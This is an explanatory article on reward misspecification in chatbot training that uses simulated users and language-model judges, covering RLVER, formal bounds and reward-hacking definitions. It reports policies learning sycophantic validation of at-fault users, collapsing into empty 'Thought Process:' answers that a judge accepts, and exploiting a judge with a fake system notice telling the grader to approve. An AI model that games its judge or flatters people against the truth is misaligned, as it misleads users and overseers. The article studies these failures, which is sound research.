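# Reward misspecification in environments simulated by language models

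## Training a policy in a simulated conversation

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward that training increases and the result the designer wants. It is a classic problem in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. It has taken a new form since developers began training chatbots in simulated conversations, where one language model plays the user and the same model or another scores the result. No person takes part, so the simulation's errors about people can carry over into the chatbot's behaviour.

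In *RLVER*, a Tencent project, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to comfort distressed users. A second language model played the user. The simulated user's emotion score, on a scale from 0 to 100, moved up or down after every reply, and the score at the end of the conversation was the reward. Training raised the model's result on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top commercial model on the benchmark at the time. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and the benchmark.

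*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what else a chatbot learns from this reward. In RLVER's pool of 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe users who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, and the chatbot cannot see which ones. The researchers retrained the same starting model with the share of these validation-seekers set at 0, 12, 24.6 or 50%. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had found half of the posters at fault. The starting model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, and did not change when the training pool had none. The rise was only slightly smaller when at-fault posters added a request such as "if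 I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly", at 11 points compared with 13 without the request.

The experiment had no human users, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether real people's reactions would train the same habit. Still, a chatbot can evidently score much higher while becoming readier to tell people who are at fault, and who have asked for the truth, that they did nothing wrong. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested models against simulated users who gaslight, escalate or press for validation. An RLVER-trained model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, but it was no better on their measure of how well a model tracks the user's emotional state. They limit that finding to this family of simulators.

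### The parts and the loop

A system for training a policy in a simulated conversation has three parts. The policy is the model in training, which chooses what to do at each turn. The user simulator is a language model that plays the human user. The judge is a language model that scores the conversation or a single answer. In RLVER, one model serves as both simulator and judge.

Simulated users are older than chatbots of this kind. Early ones followed rules, and a goal and an agenda of pending actions determined the user's next move, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) recounts. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces a parallel line of statistical models back to the 1990s. Most developers now use a role-playing simulator, which is a general language model prompted to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator is instead trained on what real users wrote.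 The choice matters because off-the-shelf models can distort how difficult the interaction is, as *MIMESIS* (2026) reports. Simulated users have also become more demanding. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, orders them from cooperative customers with a task to vague, emotional and persona-driven users, and finds that reward design has grown more elaborate alongside them.

One training episode in RLVER runs as follows.

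1. The system draws a user profile, with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The user's opening message follows from it.
2. The policy receives the conversation so far and writes a reply.
3. The simulator works out how the reply would affect this user, writes "inner thoughts" to justify the change, and updates the emotion score.
4. From the new score, the persona and the goals, the simulator writes the user's next message. The loop returns to step 2.
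5. The episode ends when the simulated user reaches the emotional goal, when the score falls to zero, or after ten turns. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights.

Other systems keep this loop but change the scoring. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) lets a conversation run for at most five exchanges, then has two separate judges score the transcript out of ten and averages their scores. The judges also receive a summary of the user's goal, which the policy never sees. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply separately by simulating the next one to three turns and measuring how much the simulated user's emotional and cognitive state improves.

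### Why developers simulate the user

One reason to simulate users is scale. Each of Zhang and colleagues' main training runs used 12,800 conversations (100 steps, with 32 simulated users per step and four conversations per user), and their central comparison needed ten runs. Suh and colleagues also cite cost, and the safety of the people who would otherwise have to talk to an undertrained model. Safety is a serious concern in emotional support. RLVER's starting model ended 76% of its benchmark conversations with an emotion score below 10, and few developers would want to put distressed people through such conversations.

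Simulation also lets researchers test several replies to the same message, each as if it were the first, which no study with people could do. Bo and colleagues save the simulated user's mental state at a given turn, try one reply, restore the state and try another.

Recorded conversations with real people are the main alternative to simulation, but the user's side of a recording is fixed. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of a tutoring model that makes a small mistake in its first turn. A real pupil would object or get confused, and the conversation would then differ from anything in the expert-led recordings. A model trained only on these recordings has had no practice recovering from its own errors.

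### Reinforcement learning in outline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The same terms apply to a support chatbot.

| Term | Thermostat | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State: the situation now | Room temperature, say 65°F | The conversation so far and the user's hidden condition |
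| Action: what the learner does | Heater on or off | The next reply |
| Policy: the rule that gives each action a probability in each state | For instance, "on below 70°F" | The language model in training |
| Transition: how the state changes | The room warms or cools | The user answers |
| Reward: the score | 1 within 2° of the target, otherwise 0 | Final emotion score divided by 100 |
| Episode: one complete run | A stretch of heating and cooling | One conversation |
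| Return: reward added up over the episode | Number of steps near the target | The final reward, since no other counts |

In a dialogue planner, the action is a conversational strategy, which a language model puts into words, and a separate formula determines the reward. In all these systems, the policy sees only part of the state. RLVER's simulator holds the user's goal and emotion score, but the policy sees only the text. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting the user's goal from the opening message gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two types. A policy that cannot tell which users want validation can still raise its average reward by giving everyone more validation.

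At first the thermostat switches the heater more or less at random. A policy gradient method runs many episodes and shifts the policy's parameters so that actions with good outcomes become more probable. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the step, the update that Lambert describes is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr]\,\Psi_t$$

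Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes this action more likely. The number $\Psi_t$ measures how good the outcome was. The update makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The derivation of this rule has a consequence for simulated users. The probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ is a product:

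$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the probability of drawing this user and opening message, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the policy's reply, and the last factor is the probability of the user's reaction, which the simulator generates during training. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the other two factors drop out of the gradient. The simulator therefore affects the update only through the conversations it produces and the scores that come with them. If one reply scores well because it would help a person and another scores equally well because of a quirk in the simulator, the update reinforces both equally.

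*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates $\Psi_t$ by comparing replies. The policy produces several replies from the same starting point, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four replies with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would get values of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training reinforces the last two and discourages the first two. Because replies are compared only within their group, if none of the four tells the user an unwelcome truth, the comparison cannot show that a candid reply might have scored better. Zhang and colleagues note that their policy seldom produced replies that challenged the user.

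Most recipes also subtract a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently the policy and the model it started from spread probability over possible replies. The larger the penalty's coefficient, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it can change to increase reward.

### When the score and the aim come apart

The designer of a support chatbot presumably wants people to be better off after talking to it. A simulation with no people in it cannot measure this true objective directly, so training instead raises a proxy reward, the number that the simulator and judge produce together. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat reward misspecification as a matter of ranking. The proxy reward is misspecified if it ranks two conversations in the opposite order from the designer's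 preference.

Training on a misspecified reward can fail to improve a policy without making it worse. An assistant that Suh and colleagues trained against a role-playing simulator earned higher rewards, but people preferred it to the untrained version only about 51% of the time. Reward hacking is more serious, because optimising the proxy reward leaves the policy doing worse on the true objective than before training. Whether Zhang and colleagues' chatbots are an example of reward hacking depends on the true objective. If it includes giving honest answers to people who ask for them, they are, since the starting model was more candid. If it is only that users feel better afterwards, the experiment cannot show whether they are, because it had no users.

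The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an untrained model's conversations, a higher emotion score probably goes with better support, because a reply that ignores the user's trouble is poor support and also scores badly. Training then moves the policy towards conversations that the untrained model rarely produced, and nobody has checked that the link holds there.

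Wang and colleagues at Tencent anticipated this objection. They call their emotion scores verifiable because each change follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the goals and the conversation so far, and they argue that this avoids the opacity of a learned reward model. They found no sign that the policy was raising its score by writing longer replies. They also point to evidence that the scores correlate with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological instrument. All this makes the reward easier to audit but does not ensure that it is correct. A simulator can carry out a validation-seeking profile faithfully, with every step open to inspection, and still reward the policy for telling people what they want to hear.

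### The simulator's place in both environment and reward

Lambert points out that ordinary training on human feedback usually has no state transitions. A prompt comes from a dataset, the model writes one answer, and the episode ends. In a simulated conversation, the user simulator supplies the transitions, since its messages determine what the policy responds to next. Those messages also make up about half of the transcript that a judge scores.

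One mistake by the simulator can therefore affect both the conversation the policy trains on and the reward it receives. In an example from Wang and colleagues' work on calibrated training, an assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it and ask for a revision, but an overly agreeable simulator accepts it with a compliment. The next turn then starts with a contented user, so the policy gets no practice in repairing a bad edit, and a judge reading the transcript sees a user who seems pleased.

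A separate judge offers only limited protection against bias in the simulated users. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. This model saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. With the new rating, policies from a pool with 50% validation-seekers were still 13 points more likely than policies from a pool with none to clear at-fault authors who had asked for honesty. The gap with the emotion score was 17 points. When the pool held no validation-seekers, the new rating left the policy where it started, so the rating itself was not the cause. The rating correlated with the emotion score at 0.76, and the researchers think it plausible that the users' visible reactions revealed their hidden preference to the judge.

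Another RLVER experiment shows how much the simulator affects training. Tencent's researchers built a more demanding simulated user, which accepted 33% of the policy's strategies, compared with 52% for the standard user, and revealed less about its emotions and needs. Policies trained with the demanding user did worse than those trained with the standard one, even when tested with the demanding user. In those tests, models that write out their reasoning before replying scored 44.7 instead of 59.6, and models that do not scored 25.9 instead of 47.7. The reasoning model also became worse at offering workable solutions. The researchers think this is probably because most of its training conversations never reached the point where advice would have been appropriate.

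## Stating the true objective and locating the errors in its proxy

A policy's score in simulation can differ from how well it would do with real people. The judge may score a conversation wrongly, or the simulated user may behave in ways no real user would, so that the judge scores conversations that would never happen with a real one.

### Splitting the gap

Let $\tau$ be a whole conversation. Its true score $R^*(\tau)$, between 0 and 1, is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of the facts and consequences. The judge's score is $\hat R(\tau)$, also between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ produces conversations with distribution $P_\pi$ when it talks to real users and $\hat P_\pi$ when it talks to simulated ones. Its true value and proxy value are

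$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\pi}[R^*(\tau)],\qquad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \hat P_\pi}[\hat R(\tau)]$$

Adding and subtracting the true score of the simulated conversations splits the difference in two:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}-J_{\text{true}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_\pi}[\hat R-R^*]}_{\text{judge's error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_\pi}[R^*]-\mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[R^*]}_{\text{simulated users' error}}$$

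The judge's error is its average mistake on simulated conversations. The simulated users' error is zero if they behave exactly like real users. The two errors can have opposite signs, so a judge that scores too harshly can offset simulated users who are too easy-going, and the total error may be small even when both errors are large.

Splitting the error this way requires a true score for conversations in which no person took part, so the designer has to imagine that a real person wrote the user's messages. If no real person would have written them, the true score depends partly on convention, and choosing a different convention moves error from one term to the other without changing their sum.

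In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same division and measure both parts. They used τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and automatic reward. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and gave all their information early. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Language models also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall quality.

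### A worst-case bound

If the judge errs by at most $e$ on any conversation, the judge's term is at most $e$. For the users' term, suppose that after any conversation so far, the distributions of the real and the simulated user's next message differ by at most $d$ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

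A total variation of $d$ also means that one can pair draws from the two distributions so that they match with probability $1-d$. The bound follows from this pairing. Suppose a real and a simulated conversation start with the same opening message, and the policy gives the same reply in both as long as the transcripts match.

1. At each turn the two users write the same message with probability at least $1-d$.
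2. The transcripts therefore stay identical for all $T$ turns with probability at least $(1-d)^T$, which is never less than $1-Td$.
3. Identical transcripts have the same true score. Transcripts that have parted can differ in score by at most 1. The users' term is therefore at most $Td$.

Together,

$$|J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)|\le e+Td$$

With $e = 0.1$, $d = 0.05$ and $T = 8$, the gap can be as large as $0.1 + 8 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. A proxy value of 0.8 would be compatible with any true value from 0.3 to 1. The simulated users contribute up to 0.4 of the gap, although each of their turns is only 5% off. To cut that to 0.1, the developer would have to reduce $d$ to 0.0125.

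This simple bound counts some error twice because it keeps adding error for conversations that have already departed from reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid the double counting by tracking only the probability mass that the real and simulated processes still share. Applied to a single final score, their argument gives $1-(1-e)(1-d)^T$, or about 0.40 in the worked case.

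Even an error of 0.40 is too large for judging whether training helped. The proxy's scores for the starting and trained policies can each be off by that amount, in opposite directions, so only a proxy gain above about 0.81 would guarantee a real gain. RLVER's gain of 66 points out of 100 would not be enough if its simulator and judge had errors of this size.

Some systems reward every turn instead of the whole conversation. An early departure from reality then affects all the later rewards. Wang and colleagues, in their work on calibrated training, show that the simulated users' part of the bound grows with the square of the number of turns, $T$. The maximum total reward also grows, so the error as a share of that maximum grows only in proportion to $T$.

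Actual gaps are usually much smaller than such bounds. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for learned simulators with learned rewards and checks it on 525 artificial control problems. The bound held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. In a few cases the actual gap came within 0.1% of the bound, so gaps close to the worst case can happen. Zhou and colleagues' study allows a more direct check on the users' term, because only the customer changed. They compared the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks grouped by difficulty. The average difference ranged from 0.096 to 0.220 across 16 of the simulators, compared with 0.081 between two groups of people. These figures are for one fixed agent, with no training against the simulators between measurements.

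Total variation is also a strict measure for text. A simulator that never makes typos could have a $d$ close to 1 even if it reacted like a person in every way that matters. The bound is useful only if $d$ ignores differences that affect neither the policy's replies nor the true score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but still gives every policy its correct value.

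### Why accuracy before training is not enough

The bound assumes limits that hold for every conversation, which nobody can check. A developer can instead sample conversations from the starting policy, have people score them, and average the judge's errors. That average fairly estimates the judge's error on the starting policy's conversations. Training then changes which conversations occur, so the average error can rise even though the judge hasn't changed.

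How far it can rise depends on how much more likely training makes each conversation. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $\pi_1$ for the trained one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\pi_1}}|\hat R-R^*|\;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\pi_0}}|\hat R-R^*|,\qquad C=\max_\tau \frac{\hat P_{\pi_1}(\tau)}{\hat P_{\pi_0}(\tau)}$$

The simulator's probabilities cancel in $C$, which leaves the product of the factors by which training changed the probability of each of the policy's replies. If training doubles the probability of each of the eight replies in a conversation, the conversation becomes 256 times as likely. A measured error of 0.01 then guarantees only that the new error is at most 2.56, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. If the trained policy can produce a conversation that the starting policy could not, $C$ is infinite.

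Training also reinforces the judge's overratings along with real quality, so it does not change the conversations at random. It can exploit errors in simulated behaviour in the same way. Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They tested this on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a simulator built from the experience of a reward-seeking policy failed on three of the four. When the researchers instead collected data by seeking out the simulator's mistakes, the policies came close to the best possible result on all four, with the same amount of data. The argument does not depend on physics, although all four tasks were physics problems with no simulated people.

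The same condition appears in research on learning from recorded data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that standard guarantees require data that cover every policy the algorithm might choose. Pessimistic algorithms, which stay close to the data, need good coverage only of the policy they have to match. The requirement is awkward for a simulated user because Wang and colleagues' bound measures the simulator's error in real conversations with the policy under evaluation. A developer who wants a guarantee for the trained policy therefore has to let it talk to real people first.

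### Where the errors enter

One source of error is that the simulated user may approve too readily. Wang and colleagues report that prompted simulators tend to accept wrong answers and to prematurely reveal the correct answer, which is in their instructions. A tutoring policy could then earn its reward without teaching anything. If the simulator also produces the score, as in RLVER, its excessive approval affects both terms of the split.

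In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list length, formatting and an authoritative tone among the surface features that can raise a judge's score. They also note that a flawed judge may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. A coded check also fails to measure some of what matters. τ-bench's automatic reward tests whether the final database matches the expected one, and Zhou and colleagues found that this reward was largely unrelated to the quality people perceived.

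The rule that ends an episode can also create error. In RLVER, reaching the emotional goal ends the conversation, so a policy could reach it by promising something it could not do and never face the turn in which the user asks for what was promised. A conversation with a real user would continue past that point.

Other effects come after the conversation has ended. If a chatbot tells someone that a quarrel with a friend wasn't their fault, they may feel better that evening, decide not to apologise, and lose the friend. If the designer cares about the friendship, the judge's score leaves out the most important effect.

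Finally, the user or the judge may lack the facts. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a small grid world in which a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Similarly, a customer service agent could announce a refund it never made, and the simulated customer and the judge would have only its statement to go on because neither can look at the account.

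### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A gap in value is harmless if the proxy still ranks policies correctly. A judge that adds 0.2 to every score misstates every policy's value but never favours the wrong one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their definition on this ranking. Two reward functions, with values $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

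$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks that above cleaning the other two rooms. The owner prefers two clean rooms to one, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks one clean room above two.

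That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first higher, with values of 0.6 and 0, but the owner prefers the second, with values of 0.6 and 1. Language models choose their words with probabilities, so their policies resemble those of a robot that can act at random.

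Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. A policy's value is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The reward function supplies the weights. Now take a set of policies that contains some policy together with all small variations on it, which mathematicians call an open set. If two reward functions weight the visits in truly different ways, some small variation raises one total and lowers the other. On such a set, then, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because these sets also contain small variations in every direction.

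For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward there is some proxy that is unhackable on the list, ranks the policies differently from the true reward, and still distinguishes between some of them. This result applies to a developer choosing among a few saved versions of a model. But it establishes only that such a proxy exists, so the developer cannot use it to determine whether their own proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

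The same paper extends the definition from rewards to simulators. It assumes the reward is exact and examines when an imperfect simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the set of policies contains an open set, every simulator misranks some pair unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. A perfect judge would therefore not make a flawed user simulator safe. For simulators, even a finite set of policies gives no general guarantee.

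*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rule of thumb for how large ranking errors can be when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Suppose the simulator's error per step is $\delta$ in total variation and the policies effectively plan $H$ steps ahead. If two policies rank in opposite orders under the true and simulated returns, the gaps between them cannot both be larger than about $\delta H^2$. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $H = 10$, that allows reversals of up to 5 when the maximum return is 10. The rule is loose, but it is a reason to keep simulated conversations short when the simulator is poor.

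Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A conversation of limited length fits if the state includes the whole transcript. A more serious limit is that any reversal counts, however small or unlikely to arise in training. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Their example is a dishwashing robot that might solve climate change, though it is very unlikely to learn how while being trained to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy does not have to lead to hacking, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice.

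### Measuring reward hacking against a base policy

Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the label doesn't distinguish good proxies from poor ones. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this objection and base their own definition on how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy, and picks a measure that correlates with the true objective under that behaviour.

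- The proxy has to correlate with the true reward, with a coefficient $r>0$, over the states and actions that the base policy visits.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy has a lower true value than the base policy: $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})$.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would call proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, though training on that would also make things worse. The requirement also sets no cap on how wrong the proxy may be in any one situation. Laidlaw and colleagues reject definitions with such a cap, because in many realistic cases the proxy is wildly wrong in states that the base policy rarely reaches. The bound $e+Td$ assumes such a cap, and for some conversations the only safe value of $e$ may be 1.

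In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The optimised cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In all five of their environments, the researchers found that the proxy correlated with the true reward until it was optimised. In one, a language model was trained on a learned model of human preferences. Its true reward, which was scored by a larger preference model because the experiment had no human raters, fell from 16.4 to 9.2. The researchers also derive a training penalty from their definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts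 the definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

For a chatbot trained in simulation, the natural base policy is the model before training. A developer can then test for reward hacking by comparing the models from before and after training on the true score with real users. The correlation that Tencent's researchers cite for RLVER's emotion scores supports the first part of the definition but does not settle the second.

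A developer can apply Skalse and colleagues' definition before any training. It covers every possible reversal, including those a particular training run would miss, but doesn't show how likely or severe they are. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition identifies actual losses but needs a trained policy, or a good prediction of one. It also leaves out wasted training, as with Suh and colleagues' assistant, and any policy that loses most of its early gains in true value but still ends above the base policy, which is easy when the base policy is weak.

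Both definitions compare averages, so neither will detect harm to a minority of users unless the true score gives that harm enough weight. For example, a support chatbot's average true value can rise if it helps most users a little more but tells a minority something harmful.

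## Estimating which errors training will amplify

The average error before training can be low even when the error about a rare behaviour is large, and training may then make that behaviour common. In the following invented example, a dialogue planner for negotiations chooses among three strategies.

| Strategy (invented) | True value | Proxy value | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a trade that suits both sides | 0.6 | 0.6 | 49% |
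| Repeat the opening offer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Threaten the other side | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1% |

The proxy reward is exactly right for the first two strategies but too high for threats, for example because the simulated counterpart gives in to them when a real one would walk out.

Multiplying each strategy's share by exp(b × proxy value), then rescaling the shares to add up to 1, imitates training. A larger b means stronger optimisation. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this reweighting gives the best possible policy when training maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient 1/b.

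| b | Share of threats | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 89% | 0.87 | −0.38 |

The true value rises at first because trades replace repeated offers. It peaks at about 0.48 near b = 3.7, when threats make up only 4% of the planner's moves. Beyond about b = 6.7, it is lower than before training, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

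A check before training would look reassuring. Under the starting policy, the two rewards correlate at about 0.66, and the proxy's average error is only 0.014. A sample of 100 moves would contain no threats 37% of the time, and the proxy would have no error on such a sample.

The starting correlation is a poor guide because it gives only the direction in which the true value first moves. With this reweighting, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy:

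$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[R^*]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_b}(R^*,\hat R)$$

That covariance is 0.018 at b = 0 and −0.011 at b = 5. How soon threats become dominant depends on how rare they are at the start and how much higher the proxy scores them than the alternatives. Here trades are 49 times as common as threats at the start, and the ratio of threats to trades grows by a factor of exp(0.3b), so the two are equally common at about b = 13.

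### A collapse into empty openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that amplified a judge's error until it dominated the policy's responses. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions, and the judge was the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and most of its other responses were similar openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct. The training included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the collapse.

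This judge would have passed an ordinary check, because it agreed with human annotators on 500 normal answers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But when Zhao and colleagues submitted only "Thought process:" as the answer, the judge accepted it on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the judge accepted a lone colon, the word "Solution" and "Thought process:" roughly 91% of the time each, so acceptance rates don't explain why training favored "Thought process:". The reason may be how often the policy produces each one. A model that writes out its reasoning presumably begins with a phrase like "Thought process:" fairly often, and seldom answers with only a colon.

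### Predicting the first loophole

Training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the flawed pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Multiplying $\hat p \times \text{FPR}$ by the number of responses in each training step, 256 in their runs, gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

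In one run, for example, the policy exploited the judge by claiming to be correct on the authority of "advanced algorithms". The starting policy made this claim in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, that makes 0.0213 × 0.61 × 256, or about 3.3 rewarded exploits per step. The judge accepted a vague appeal to theorems more often, on 90% of problems, but only 0.59% of responses made one, which gives about 1.4 rewarded exploits per step.

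The policy in all the runs was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference and supplied the only reward. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, including a lone "{", "Thought process:" and a fake system notice telling the grader to approve. On its own, the model wrote these in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with empty ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the starting policy, so a pattern's frequency varied while each judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

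Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main runs of 300 GRPO steps each, with seven judges. Of these, 24 runs used four of the judges, nine used the other three to test whether the results carried over, and three were controls with no planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

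Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited ranked first by exposure, which is false-positive rate multiplied by frequency. It also ranked first by false-positive rate in six of these runs and by frequency in two. In five runs, it ranked first by exposure but not by either factor alone.

The researchers then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four of these, a rule rejected one pattern, like a patch a developer might add for a known flaw. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

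| Runs with exploitation | Exposure named the first pattern | False-positive rate did | Frequency did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Because the researchers chose the later runs so that exposure would disagree with at least one of the simpler measures, the last two rows exaggerate how often those measures fail in general. The 12 main runs also share only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

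A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One verifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the policy's own answers, compared with 0.933 for the model it was built from. But on difficult problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one. The verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%.

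Exposure also gave a rough idea of timing. In the main runs, training did not amplify any pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded exploits per step. Among the patterns it did amplify, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation. Training seems to need a few hundred rewarded examples of a pattern to amplify it, and exposure measures how fast those examples initially accumulate.

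### Why hard prompts matter

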